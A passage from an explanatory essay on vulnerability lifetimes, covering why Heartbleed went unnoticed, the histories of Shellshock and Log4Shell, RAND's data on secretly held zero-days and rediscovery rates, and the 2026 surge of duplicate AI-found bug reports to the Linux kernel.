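This makes it unlikely that anyone was scanning the whole internet for the flaw while the networks were recording. But few organisations keep full recordings for long. Of the four, only Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had any from before November 2013, and its recordings covered about five of the 25 months in which released versions had the flaw. An attacker who chose a few targets elsewhere, or who scanned in a month without recordings, would not appear in the data.

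### Why nobody noticed

Heartbeat requests that stated their length correctly worked as intended, and even those that overstated it seldom caused a visible failure. A program that writes past the end of a block of memory often corrupts data and crashes, but one that only reads too far usually keeps running. The cryptographer Matthew Green warned in *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) that an attack left no trace. Most fuzzers at the time detected only crashes, so they could have triggered the bug without anyone noticing.

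OpenSSL's tests would not have helped much either. Wheeler says that tests commonly focus on how a program handles correct input, because ordinary users complain when that fails. Another common test connects two programs that follow the same standard, so neither sends a false length. Coverage tools list the lines that no test has run, so they can't detect a missing check, which has no line in the code. SZZ fails on such bugs for the same reason. Wheeler recommends tests that deliberately break each rule in a standard, and says these would have found Heartbleed immediately.

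Companies also sell static analysers, which search code for mistakes without running it. Regehr, in *Heartbleed and Static Analysis*, notes that one of them, Coverity, had reported 151 defects in OpenSSL, but not this one. As Lippert (2014), in *Heartbleed and static analysis*, explains, such a tool tries to follow data from the place where it enters a program to a place where it could do harm. James Kupsch and Barton Miller, whose analysis Carvalho, DeMott and colleagues (2014), in *Heartbleed 101*, summarise, identified several places in OpenSSL where a tool could lose track:

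- The code reached the message through several layers of pointers (values that give the location of other data), and a pointer does not include the size of what it points to.
- OpenSSL reused blocks of memory, so there was no direct path in the code from the creation of a block to its misuse.
- The message filled only part of its block, so a tool had to work out where the message ended as well as where the block did.
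- OpenSSL decrypted each message and checked that nobody had altered it. To a tool, these steps could look like a check that the contents were safe.

Wheeler found one existing tool, CQual++, that could reportedly detect Heartbleed without special settings. Wheeler's source, an unnamed user at a government laboratory, called the tool "a bit difficult to run and interpret", which may be why nobody had found the flaw with it earlier.

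### The memory allocator

Many people also blamed OpenSSL's memory management. When OpenSSL finished with certain blocks of memory, it kept them on its own list for reuse instead of returning them to the operating system. Its developers did this because system memory allocators, the routines that assign memory to programs, used to be slow.

OpenSSL's freelist did make the leak worse on some systems. Unangst explains in *heartbleed vs malloc.conf* that OpenBSD's allocator can overwrite old data with junk, so that an over-read returns nothing interesting, but the freelist bypassed this protection. Dukhovni (2014) adds in *Heartbleed and malloc* that old messages stayed in memory, so an attacker could retrieve fragments of email from an unpatched mail server. When Unangst switched the freelist off, OpenSSL stopped working. In *analysis of openssl freelist reuse*, he traced the failure to a different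 bug that could go unnoticed only because of the freelist.

However, tools that check memory use could detect Heartbleed despite the list. Kupsch and Miller first reported that the list hid the bug from these tools, and Wheeler repeated the claim. Wheeler and another researcher, Chris Rohlf, then read the code separately and concluded that the claim was wrong, and Kupsch and Miller corrected their paper. Christopher Celi of the US standards institute NIST confirmed the correction by sending a false heartbeat to a vulnerable version, and two memory checkers detected the over-read. Wheeler thinks the confusion is evidence that the allocator was too complicated.

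### Did OpenSSL have enough eyes?

Anyone could read OpenSSL's code, but The Register points out that perhaps only Seggelmann and Henson had studied the faulty part before other projects adopted it. Schneier writes in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and none took the time to review the code after its release. Heartbleed is a counterexample to a common reading of the programmer Eric Raymond's 1999 claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which is that open-source code is safe because anyone can read it.

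OpenSSL had nearly 430,000 lines of code, a core team of four and one full-time worker. Steve Marquess, president of the foundation that raises money for OpenSSL, said it needed half a dozen full-time workers, according to IT Pro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. More staff would probably have meant more reviews, but an expert on the project did review the heartbeat code and missed the mistake.

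Seggelmann concluded that too few people were looking. Datamation's *Does Heartbleed disprove open source is safer* calls this argument circular. If every undiscovered bug proves that there were not enough eyes, no bug can count against Raymond's claim. A testable version would be that code with more reviewers has fewer bugs left, or that its bugs are shorter-lived. Datamation cites the software engineer Robert Glass, who says that the number of reviewers does not correlate with the number of bugs they report.

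The computer scientist Steven Bellovin made a more practical objection in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014). He wrote that people must really look at the code, using automated tools as well as their eyes, and must know how to build secure systems, which most programmers have never learned. On this view, many casual readers might contribute less than one person with the right training and a reason to look.

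Raymond's longer, more modest version of the idea is that with enough testers and developers, somebody will quickly work out what is causing almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. This describes problems people have already run into. OpenSSL had millions of users, but heartbeats caused them no trouble that they could report. Once Mehta had seen the mistake, the fix was obvious. Heartbleed is therefore strong evidence against the popular version of the saying, but little evidence for or against the longer one.

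Defenders of open source replied that outsiders could find the flaw only because the code was public. TechSpot's *German programmer who inadvertently introduced the Heartbleed bug admits oversight* reports that Seggelmann said the discovery showed the power of open source. Schneier (2014), in *Dan Geer on Heartbleed and Software Monocultures*, quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who agreed that nobody would have known about Heartbleed otherwise but added that openness was "no talisman against error". The defenders' argument is fair for Mehta, who read the source code. It is weaker for Codenomicon, which found the flaw twelve days later, because a fuzzer can send messages to a running server without access to its source. The company could probably have found the same mistake in a proprietary library.

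### Finding it again in six hours

A year after the disclosure, Boeck (2015) tested whether a general-purpose fuzzer could have found Heartbleed (*How Heartbleed could've been found*). He used american fuzzy lop (AFL), which detects when an input makes the program take a new path and builds further inputs from it. He combined it with AddressSanitizer, a memory checker that stops a program as soon as it reads outside its allotted memory, so that an over-read causes a crash.

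AFL could read its inputs only from files, not from a network, so Boeck wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL connected to each other, and he saved each message of the opening exchange as a file. He gave AFL the first message to alter. After about six hours, the program crashed while trying to read 32,768 bytes from a block of 17,736, in the function that handles heartbeats. He had not given AFL an example or description of a heartbeat.

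This is better evidence than Celi's test, which used a message already known to trigger the bug. It is also better than the result from GrammaTech, another maker of static analysers. GrammaTech's tool could follow data from the network, but the company normally left this feature off because it was too slow. The tool found Heartbleed when staff turned the feature on for the right section of code. Wheeler does not count this as a success, because people don't need a tool to find a problem when they already know where it is.

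Boeck tried not to use what he knew about the bug, but he still knew that OpenSSL's network code had a serious over-read, which gave him good reason to build an unusual test program and leave it running. A tester in 2013 would have had to choose among many libraries, and many parts of each, without knowing whether there was anything to find. The tools were also worse then. AddressSanitizer had been available since 2012, but Boeck recalls that AFL was barely known when Heartbleed came out, and that he had failed to make an early version of AFL work with AddressSanitizer.

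The fuzzer's inventor, Michal Zalewski (2015), wondered why nobody had run such a test sooner. He asked whether the set-up had been too counterintuitive and whether he could remove the obstacles. Arnold (2015), in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, replied that saving messages as files was clever but would not work for much beyond the opening exchanges of a few protocols. Fuzzing of open-source libraries grew a lot after 2014, partly because such tests became easier to set up.

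Durumeric and colleagues thought it likely that a code review would have found the flaw. Mehta found it in his review after Henson had missed it in his, although both were experts reading the same few lines. Boeck also ran his fuzzer on the newest version of OpenSSL, which had no bugs he knew of, and it found nothing. He could not tell whether the code had no more bugs of that kind or his test could not reach them.

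## Shellshock and Log4Shell, two features that became vulnerabilities

Shellshock, a vulnerability in the program bash, and Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the Java library Log4j, both came from convenience features that did roughly what their programmers wanted. The features became dangerous because other software passed them text written by strangers. Reviewers had no written rule to help them catch either problem, whereas Heartbleed's programmer had left out a check that a written standard required.

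### How bash passed on its functions

Bash is a shell, a program that reads commands and runs them. People type commands into it, and many programs start it in the background to run other programs. A program that starts another can pass it environment variables, which are named pieces of text such as the user's preferred language.

Bash users can group several commands under one name, as a function. In August 1989 Brian Fox, then the lead developer, added a way for bash to hand functions to any new copy of itself that it started. As Wheeler (2014) describes in *Shellshock*, the first copy stored the function as text in an environment variable, and the new copy checked all its variables as it started. If a variable's text began with a particular sequence of four characters, bash treated it as a function and passed it to its parser, the part of the program that interprets commands.

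This should have been harmless, because defining a function does not run it. But bash kept parsing past the end of the function and immediately ran any text it found there as commands.

Ordinary use never revealed this. Bachmeyer (2025) explains in *How to do secure coding and create secure software* that bash itself never wrote anything after the function, so there was no extra text to run. Stéphane Chazelas, who found the flaw, doubts that thorough testing in 1989 would have caught it. In a reply on Stack Exchange, he wrote that testers would have checked whether a function arrived in the new copy, which it did.

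### Strangers' text reaches bash

In 1989 there was no web, and few people had reason to expect hostile text in an environment variable. That changed around 1993, when web servers began to use the Common Gateway Interface (CGI), a standard way to pass a visitor's request to another program. The server copies details of the request, such as the browser's name, into environment variables, and the visitor's computer can put any text in those details.

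CGI starts the names of variables made from these details with "HTTP_", so a visitor cannot replace an important variable, such as the one that lists where to find programs. But bash examined the text of every variable, whatever its name. A visitor could therefore send a function with a command after it, and the server would run the command.

The web program did not have to be written in bash. Many programs use the shell for small jobs such as sending an email, and the shell inherits the visitor's variables. Someone checking such a program would see only a fixed, harmless mail command. *Bash gets shellshocked* (Edge, 2014) lists other ways for outside text to reach bash, including two mail servers, restricted remote logins, and the software that fetches a computer's network settings.

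Some programmers had already guarded against part of the problem. Chazelas pointed out in his answer to Deer Hunter that sudo, a tool for running commands with extra privileges, removed variables whose text looked like a function. Bash also ignored such variables when it ran with extra privileges. Those precautions were meant for attackers who already had an account on the machine and could choose both the names and the contents of variables. Apparently nobody considered an attacker who could choose only the contents.

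### A flaw found by guessing how the code worked

Chazelas found the flaw on the morning of 12 September 2014. In *Stéphane Chazelas*, Chazelas (2014) says he had neither read bash's code nor seen an attack. In July he had found a vulnerability in the GNU C library that also involved environment variables. While thinking about it, he remembered bash's little-known way of passing on functions and wondered how its programmer had written it. The simplest way would leave a big security hole, and that was the way Fox had chosen.

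He reported the flaw that afternoon to Chet Ramey, the maintainer of bash, and to several Linux distributors. Ramey wrote a first patch about five hours later, but it was easy to bypass. After more attempts, the group published the flaw and a fix together on 24 September.

Many early reports dated the flaw to 1992. Chazelas (2014), in *Shellshock timeline*, wrote on 3 October that the feature was definitely not in bash 1.05 or 1.12. Eric Kobrin of the internet company Akamai then found an old copy of version 1.05 that contained it. The copy's change log, which Fox noted he updated "too irregularly", recorded the feature's addition on 5 August 1989 and the release of version 1.03, the first to include it, on 1 September. Chazelas wrote on 4 October that this removed any doubt. The flaw's code lifetime is therefore just over 25 years, but it would have been recorded as about 22 if nobody had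 kept that copy.

Wheeler thinks people would have seen the danger much sooner if the manual had explained how bash recognised functions, instead of saying only that bash could pass them on. But Fox had described the method, including the characters that bash looked for, in a public message in September 1989. That didn't help readers see the danger because their environment variables did not yet contain text from strangers. By the time they did, few people would have remembered the message. Wheeler had used bash daily since about 1995 without knowing that the feature existed.

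### Five more flaws in a week

The fix of 24 September made bash stop parsing a variable at the end of the function definition. But bash still sent any variable that looked like a function to its parser, which was not designed to handle hostile text. Florian Weimer of the software company Red Hat warned about this two and a half hours after the announcement. Less than five hours later, Tavis Ormandy of Google published a parser bug that bypassed the fix.

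By 1 October researchers had found five flaws besides the original, each with its own CVE. Michal Zalewski found two of them with his fuzzer AFL, which Boeck later used to rediscover Heartbleed. In *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)*, Zalewski (2014) reports that he gave AFL one short, valid function to alter and ran it for a couple of hours on a single processor core. AFL also found three of the four flaws that people had already reported.

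One of his two finds was almost as serious as the original flaw. His demonstration of it did not work on older versions of bash, and he suspected that the mistake was only a few years old. It was probably found sooner because the original flaw, which was 25 years old, had been discovered.

A fuzzer could have found these bugs sooner, but nobody had thought that bash's parser needed fuzzing. Chazelas wrote that most shells have parser bugs in unusual cases, but that these don't matter if the parser reads only text its user trusts. According to Wheeler, Zalewski said that before Shellshock, most people would not have thought it worth their time to check bash for security flaws.

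Weimer proposed a broader fix, which Ramey adopted on 27 September. Bash then accepted functions only from variables whose names had a special prefix and suffix. A web visitor cannot choose such names, so the visitor's text no longer reached the parser, which still had bugs. Ramey corrected four of them between 1 and 5 October. Between the broader fix and these corrections, the four bugs were still defects but no longer vulnerabilities, because attackers could not reach them.

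### How a log entry could run code

Programs keep logs, records of events that help people work out later what went wrong. An online shop might log every failed login, including the name the visitor typed. Log4j keeps logs for programs written in Java. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit.

Log4j can also replace a marker in a piece of text with a value that it looks up. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts set up by the US government to investigate major security incidents, traced the vulnerability to lookups through the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI) in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Somebody outside the Log4j team requested this feature in July 2013 and supplied the code. The team reviewed the code and added it on 18 July.

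JNDI lets a Java program look up data and objects by name in a directory, a service that stores them, often on another computer. In *A Journey from JNDI/LDAP Manipulation to Remote Code Execution Dream Land*, Muñoz and Mirosh explain that a program can give JNDI a full network address instead of a simple name, and that this address overrides the directory the program's developers chose. They also explain that the directory can reply with instructions for building an object, which can make Java download code from elsewhere and run it.

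Log4j looked for markers in the messages it logged as well as in its own settings. Looking only in the settings would have been fairly safe, because the program's owner controls them. But an attacker could type a marker with the address of their own server into a login form. When the program logged the failed login, Log4j would contact that server, and Java would run the code the server supplied. Each step was a feature, and a programmer who logged a visitor's name had no reason to expect that doing so could run an attacker's code.

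### The public warning of 2016

Muñoz and Mirosh, of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, presented their research at the Black Hat security conference in August 2016. They had studied an attack on Java programs in web browsers and realised that the same method worked against servers. In this attack, which they called "JNDI injection", attackers who can control the name in a JNDI lookup can run their own code on the server. eWeek's *HPE Warns of JNDI Java Injection Flaws* (2016) covered the talk a week later, and the Board lists other public research on related risks from 2015, 2017 and 2019.

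Anyone who knew of this research could have searched open-source Java code for JNDI lookups that used text from outside the program. Log4j was popular and its code was public, yet more than five years passed before anyone reported the flaw to Apache. One likely reason is that finding it required knowing both that JNDI lookups were dangerous and that Log4j performed them on the messages it logged. Many Java security researchers knew about the danger, but probably few would have guessed that a logging library performed such lookups.

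### From private report to public attack

A security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021, with a working demonstration. Apache decided it could not keep the flaw secret while others prepared, because too many organisations used Log4j. Its developers discussed and wrote the fix in public, as usual. They had a candidate version ready by 6 December but did not yet announce that it fixed a security flaw.

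On 9 December the Alibaba engineer told Apache that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. A security company had posted a partly hidden screenshot of an attack. Because its post analysed the candidate version, the Cyber Safety Review Board thought the company might have found the flaw by studying the fix, but could not confirm this. Apache released the fixed version, 2.15.0, on 10 December, earlier than planned.

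Researchers reported another flaw in that version that let attackers run code, and Apache released 2.16.0 on 14 December. Version 2.17.0 followed within days to fix a flaw that could make a program stop working. Version 2.17.1, released at the end of the month, fixed a flaw that attackers could exploit only with access to Log4j's settings file. Researchers also reported a flaw in the old Log4j 1.2.

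The Board looked for attacks from before the disclosure. The earliest it found took place over two days from 1 December, after the private report but before the WeChat post. The technology company that saw this activity thought it was consistent with somebody testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration. The Board also examined classified government information and found no other use of the vulnerability before 9 December by anyone, including Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean attackers.

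This is good evidence that nobody was attacking large numbers of machines in the preceding eight years. It is weaker evidence against a few careful attacks, because the Board relied on what organisations had recorded and were willing to share, and many did not track the use of Log4Shell at all. Chazelas likewise had no reason to think anyone had used Shellshock before its disclosure, but said he could not rule it out.

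Attacks began quickly once each flaw was public. Five days after the Log4j disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts a second to exploit it, although such counts are hard to split between attackers and researchers. The Board found that attackers used the Log4j flaw less than many experts had predicted.

### What a reviewer might have seen

The Board concluded that a focused review in 2013 could have found the Log4j flaw if the reviewer had enough experience with the security risks of JNDI, but the volunteers had no such reviewer. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw, but that an extensive code audit might have. Their claim about testing is plausible because automated tests need some sign of failure, and a lookup that contacts the address it was given is working as designed. Even a mathematical proof that Log4j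 met its specification would have missed the flaw if the specification included these lookups.

In 2013, however, very few people could have done the review that the Board describes, because the earliest public warning on its list is from 2015. Reviewers would have had to work out the attack alone, but by 2017 they could have read about it in a conference paper. The Board's finding is therefore more convincing as a criticism of the later years, when nobody re-examined code that the team had already accepted.

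Chazelas similarly thought that a security researcher looking for vulnerabilities in bash would probably have found Shellshock, because the obvious first step is to list where a program gets its input. But researchers who worried about shells usually examined the scripts people wrote for them, which often had security flaws, and not the shell itself.

### What the two flaws had in common

| | Shellshock | Log4Shell |
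|---|---|---|
| Feature added | 5 August 1989 | 18 July 2013 |
| Private report | 12 September 2014 | 24 November 2021 |
| Public disclosure | 24 September 2014 | 9 December 2021 |
| Age at disclosure | 25.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Further CVEs within three weeks | 5 | 4 |

Neither flaw caused a crash or a wrong result that an ordinary user would notice. Hardly anyone has a reason to type a JNDI address into a login form or give their browser a name that looks like a bash function. Both programs were in constant use, but the faulty features almost never received the unusual input that would have exposed them.

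Many of the people at risk also did not know they were using the software. Almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on Log4j by mid-December 2021, and many other products contained it through several layers of dependencies. Apache had no list of users to warn. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. Bash was easier to locate, but it was hard to tell which programs might start it with untrusted text in its environment variables.

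The clusters of further CVEs show how much the rate of discovery depends on attention. The constant chance of discovery implied by the curve of Alexopoulos and colleagues may be a fair average over thousands of vulnerabilities, but it describes bash's parser poorly, because nobody reported these bugs for years and then there were five reports in a week. Researchers should also be careful about treating the six bash CVEs as independent observations, since all six would probably have lasted about a year longer if Chazelas had thought about the feature a year later.

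### When the clock should start

Shellshock's 25 years start with Fox's change in 1989. Counting from when web servers began to put strangers' text into environment variables gives about 21 years, which may be a better measure of how long people were at risk. As with the binary search bug, the change that made the code dangerous does not appear in the project's own history, so an algorithm that searches that history cannot find the later date.

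The starting date also depends on which program was at fault. Weimer (2014), in *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond*, saw two bugs in Shellshock. Bash ran text it should not have trusted, and the network could reach a part of bash that should never have been exposed to it. He suggested that if somebody had noticed the problem when the first web server used CGI, people might have called it a bug in CGI rather than bash, and it would have had a very short lifetime.

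Zalewski (2014), in *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond*, replied that the problem would not have stayed a CGI bug for long. He guessed that the mail program Sendmail had been affected from the start. If he is right, some users were already at risk then, and the 25-year figure is fair for them too. He also thought that assigning blame precisely was usually unhelpful, and preferred to fix the problem where it was easiest to fix, in bash.

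Others, including Fair (2015) in *Interesting post by Rob Pike in 1985*, blamed web programmers for not cleaning the data they received. Random832 (2015) answered in the same discussion that a bash script could not do this, because bash ran the attacker's commands before it reached the script's first line. That answer seems decisive for bash scripts. A program in another language could have removed the variables before starting the shell, but its programmer would have needed to know about a feature that even experts had not heard of.

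The period of risk also differed between machines. In 2006, Ubuntu switched to a smaller shell, dash, for running scripts, and Debian, another version of Linux, later did the same. Both switched mainly because dash was faster. Dash did not have the flaw, so the switch removed much of the risk for their users years before anyone knew of Shellshock, although the flaw remained in bash.

The start date is easier to choose for Log4Shell. Programs were already logging text from outside when the Log4j team added JNDI lookups, so people were at risk as soon as they used a version that included them. That was 2013 for those who tried the test version and 2014 for those who waited for the finished one. In a 2016 talk, researchers explained the method needed to find the flaw. Counting from that talk gives 5.3 years, which measures how long the flaw remained after the method was public.

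A study of how long mistakes stay in code should still count from the commit, because its date is usually available and means the same thing in every project. But it should not treat all of a lifetime like Shellshock's as time in which reviewers missed a danger. To see the danger in August 1989, a reviewer would have had to foresee how people would use bash on a web that did not yet exist.

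## Zero-day vulnerabilities known to a few and kept secret

The people who found Shellshock and Log4Shell reported them privately so that the maintainers could fix them. Others keep a flaw secret so they can use or sell it. The flaw then counts as undiscovered in public records, although somebody may have known about it for years. The private records that Ablon and Bogart studied at RAND are valuable because they include the dates of these secret discoveries and cover a lot of commercial software, whose version history outsiders usually cannot read.

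### One group's secret flaws

Ablon and Bogart call the group that supplied the records BUSBY to protect it. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its exploits. The data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and leave out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share. In her conference slides, Ablon counts 123 exploits for closed-source software, whose makers do not publish the code, and 74 for open-source software. Microsoft's products account for 55 and Linux for 39.

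Three analysts spent a week going through the exploits and their documentation. They usually took the date of discovery from the group's own logs. To judge whether a flaw was still secret, each analyst spent 30 to 45 minutes searching the web, vulnerability databases and mailing lists for details specific to it, such as the names of the functions involved. They had permission to test only a few exploits on the latest version of a product.

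| Status in March 2016 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Secret, in a product that its maker still updated | 66 |
| Secret, in a product that its maker had abandoned | 13 |
| Found by others, who recognised a security flaw | 69 |
| Found by others, who described only an ordinary bug | 6 |
| Published by BUSBY itself | 8 |
| Removed by code revisions | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

A search of this kind can miss a public report, which would make a flaw look secret for longer than it was. It was also sometimes unclear whether a flaw counted as secret or public. One flaw was public and fixed in a Microsoft product but still secret in another company's product that had copied the code. In another case, the public CVE entry described a flaw that could only make a program stop working, while BUSBY had used it to gain extra privileges.

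Vulnerability researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because someone revises the code, rather than because someone else finds the flaw. But in BUSBY's records, others had found 75 flaws, while code revisions had removed 21, or 45 if all the uncertain cases count as revisions.

### An average of 6.9 years

To estimate how long flaws stay secret, Ablon and Bogart used the 127 exploits that had a discovery date and either were still secret in a maintained product or had become public through someone else. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to handle right-censored data. For each period, it calculates the share of flaws still under observation that stay secret, then multiplies these shares together.

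Suppose a group holds ten secret flaws and others find one in the first year, so 90 per cent stay secret. The records for three more end after one year because the group found those flaws only a year ago. Others find one of the remaining six in the second year, so five sixths stay secret. The estimated chance of a flaw staying secret for two years is therefore 0.9 × 5/6, or 75 per cent. Counting two discoveries among ten flaws would give 80 per cent, because it would treat the three recent flaws as if they had stayed secret for a second year.

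A quarter of BUSBY's flaws became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. The estimated average was 6.9 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. This estimate assumes that the chance of discovery is constant over time, but under that assumption the first quarter would have taken about two years to become public, not 1.51.

Flaws that the group had bought from outsiders stayed secret for less time. Of nine such exploits, two stopped working when the code was revised, and the flaws behind the other seven became public after an average of 521 days. Nine exploits are too few to prove much, but a flaw is presumably harder to keep secret when more people know about it.

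### Commercial code

Secret flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years in closed-source software and 6.5 years in open-source software. The difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence intervals were wide enough that the true gap could be several years. The data don't support the idea that publishing code gets its flaws found much sooner, at least for flaws that a skilled group has chosen to exploit.

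The full lifetime of a commercial flaw is harder to measure. In July 2020 Microsoft fixed a vulnerability in the Windows DNS server, which translates website names into network addresses. The security company Check Point had found it and named it SIGRed. When the server received a certain kind of reply, it calculated how much memory to reserve but kept only 16 bits of the result. A total above 65,535 overflowed to a smaller number, much as in the binary search bug, so the server reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. Genuine replies of this kind are far smaller than that, so ordinary use did not reveal the mistake.

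People usually give SIGRed's age as 17 years, counting from Windows Server 2003, the oldest version that Check Point listed as affected. The flaw may be older, but outsiders cannot tell which change introduced it without Microsoft's version history. They also cannot rule out that someone found it before Check Point and kept it secret.

### How often others find the same flaw

Governments that know of secret flaws have to decide whether to tell the software's maker. US agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, even a process run in good faith would seldom lead to disclosure.

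Ablon and Bogart estimated the rate of rediscovery by imagining an organisation that regularly reviews its stock of flaws and throws out those that have become public. The median share thrown out was 5.76 per cent with a review once a year and 0.87 per cent with a review every 90 days.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public bug records instead. They looked at serious vulnerabilities in four open-source products and counted how many had reports from at least two separate parties:

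| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported by two or more parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures from October 2017. People often quote 15 to 20 per cent, which is closer to the first version. There, Herr and colleagues reported a rate that rose to 19.6 per cent in 2016, but they had counted some duplicates that Google's fuzzing system filed automatically, as well as repeated reports from the same person. The Chrome rate was especially unstable. It was 12.57 per cent within 60 days in the first version, 6.2 per cent in slides that Herr, Ablon and colleagues presented in mid-2017, and 10.8 per cent after the researchers checked the duplicates by hand.

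The OpenSSL rate is almost certainly too low. The two duplicates don't include Heartbleed, a famous double discovery, because the project's records credit only Neel Mehta with finding it.

### Why the estimates differ

The two studies cover very different flaws. BUSBY chose flaws that it could turn into working exploits, while Herr and colleagues included any vulnerability that the developers rated as serious. Severity seems to affect how often more than one person finds the same flaw. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programmes paying people to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that more than one person had reported 16.9 per cent of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1 per cent in the next category down. Chrome, Firefox and Android also attract many people looking for flaws, partly because their makers pay for reports.

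The studies also count rediscovery differently. In the RAND data, a flaw counts as rediscovered only when it becomes public. A foreign intelligence service that found the same flaw would probably keep it secret, so the data would miss the rediscoveries a government should worry about most. Herr and colleagues count a second report to the maker, but people have little reason to send one after a patch is out. Their rates therefore cover the time between the first report and the patch, which may be only weeks. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within about a month. If those flaws had stayed unreported and unpatched for a year, more people would probably have found them.

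Yet much of the gap comes from RAND's arithmetic. If secret flaws last 6.9 years on average and the chance of discovery is constant, the share that others find in a year should be:

1 − e^(−1 ÷ 6.9) = 13.5 per cent

The 13.5 per cent figure is more than twice the 5.76 per cent from the yearly reviews and close to the rate reported by Herr and colleagues. The yearly reviews give a lower figure partly because the stock included flaws that BUSBY had found only a few months before, and others of unknown status. The median also gives little weight to bad years. With reviews every 30 days, the median was zero because nobody found anything in at least half of those periods. But 13.5 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because the 6.9-year average leaves out flaws that stayed secret until a code revision removed them. The chance that others would find and publish a given flaw within a year was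 therefore probably between the two figures.

Older evidence from commercial software falls in the same range. Ozment (2005) found that Microsoft security bulletins credited more than one finder for just under 8 per cent of the vulnerabilities. Herr and colleagues also mention five serious flaws from a collection of hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency. Somebody else had already found one of the five, but such a small, leaked sample is weak evidence about the agency's whole stock.

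In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, the chief executive of Exodus Intelligence, a company that sells secret flaws, said that in his experience the average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Part of the difference may be real, since Brown said that patching and disclosure had become much more common in the previous five years. But an estimate from experience is likely to leave out flaws that are still secret. His maximum is also hard to reconcile with Ablon and Bogart's account that Exodus began to disclose its flaws 90 days after telling the maker because it had found some that stayed undetected for four years.

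Of 100 secret flaws, others would find about six in a year even at RAND's low rate, and 22 at the Android rate. RAND's study has no data on what other governments and criminals had found, or on how much harm a single rediscovered flaw can do. David Aitel, a former NSA researcher, therefore went too far when he told Motherboard he completely agreed that, given the low rate, the evidence did not support the idea that governments put everyone at serious risk by not disclosing flaws quickly.

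### Secret flaws in use

The average of 312 days that Bilge and Dumitraș measured is much shorter than RAND's 6.9 years. One reason is that they counted from the first recorded attack, which may be long after somebody discovered the flaw. Another is that they could study only flaws that had later become public, so their average leaves out any attack that was still secret.

Using an exploit might also expose the flaw it targets, because an attack can leave files and network traffic for defenders to find. But many of the exploits that sellers hold are never used. One team told Ablon and Bogart that this was true of about half of its exploits. None of the researchers they interviewed thought that a customer's attack had exposed a flaw that one of their exploits targeted, although sellers seldom learn how customers use an exploit.

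### Many people with the same AI models

RAND's records end in March 2016. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private groups and public bug hunters found few of the same vulnerabilities partly because they used different techniques. That explanation holds less well in 2026, when many people search the same code with similar AI models. These models have found flaws that people missed for decades.

The clearest example of this change is the Linux kernel's private list for security reports. According to the kernel developer Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), the list had received five to ten reports a day since the start of 2026, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Every day, the list also received duplicate reports of bugs from different people, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

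On 17 May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in an announcement quoted in LWN.net's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4* that the list had become almost unmanageable. He blamed "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Developers were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that they had fixed the bug a week or a month before. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guide now tells people to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The guide still tells them not to publish a way to trigger the bug.

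Some of this duplication would occur even if everyone used different tools. Suppose the kernel has 1,000 findable flaws and each report describes one at random. Among *n* reports, the expected number of matching pairs is *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2,000. Ten reports in four weeks, roughly the old rate, would produce an average of 0.045 matches, or about one every 20 months. Two hundred reports in four weeks would produce about 20 matches, or five a week, so 20 times as many reports would produce more than 400 times as many matches.

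The kernel's developers often see matching reports arrive on the same day, which suggests a common cause, such as a new model or a recent change to the code that many people check at once. The volume of reports alone would not explain this. If the timing were random, only about one in 28 matching pairs within a four-week period would fall on the same day.

Neither Tarreau nor Torvalds gives the share of reports that are duplicates, so nobody can compare the kernel's 2026 rate with the 12.7 per cent of Herr and colleagues. The rate is probably much higher for flaws that popular models find easily. If a group keeps such a flaw in open-source code secret, others will probably find it within weeks or even days. RAND's long lifetimes may still apply to flaws that the models miss, and perhaps to closed-source programs, where a model has to work from compiled code or the program's behaviour.

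Duplicates can also help researchers estimate how many flaws are left. If two teams search independently and each finds 50 flaws, ten of them the same, the usual estimate of the total is 50 × 50 ÷ 10, or 250. If both teams use the same model and share 40 of their 50 flaws, the estimate falls to about 63. The code may still contain 250 flaws, but the estimate is lower because both teams missed the same ones.

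## Continuous fuzzing and the bugs it misses

Since 2016, many open-source projects have relied on the same few fuzzers, which run every day and often catch a new bug within a week. But searches with the same tool tend to miss the same bugs, and people keep finding bugs more than ten years old in code that fuzzers have tested for years.

### How a fuzzer searches

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they record which parts of a program each input runs and use this to choose what to try next. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the procedure:

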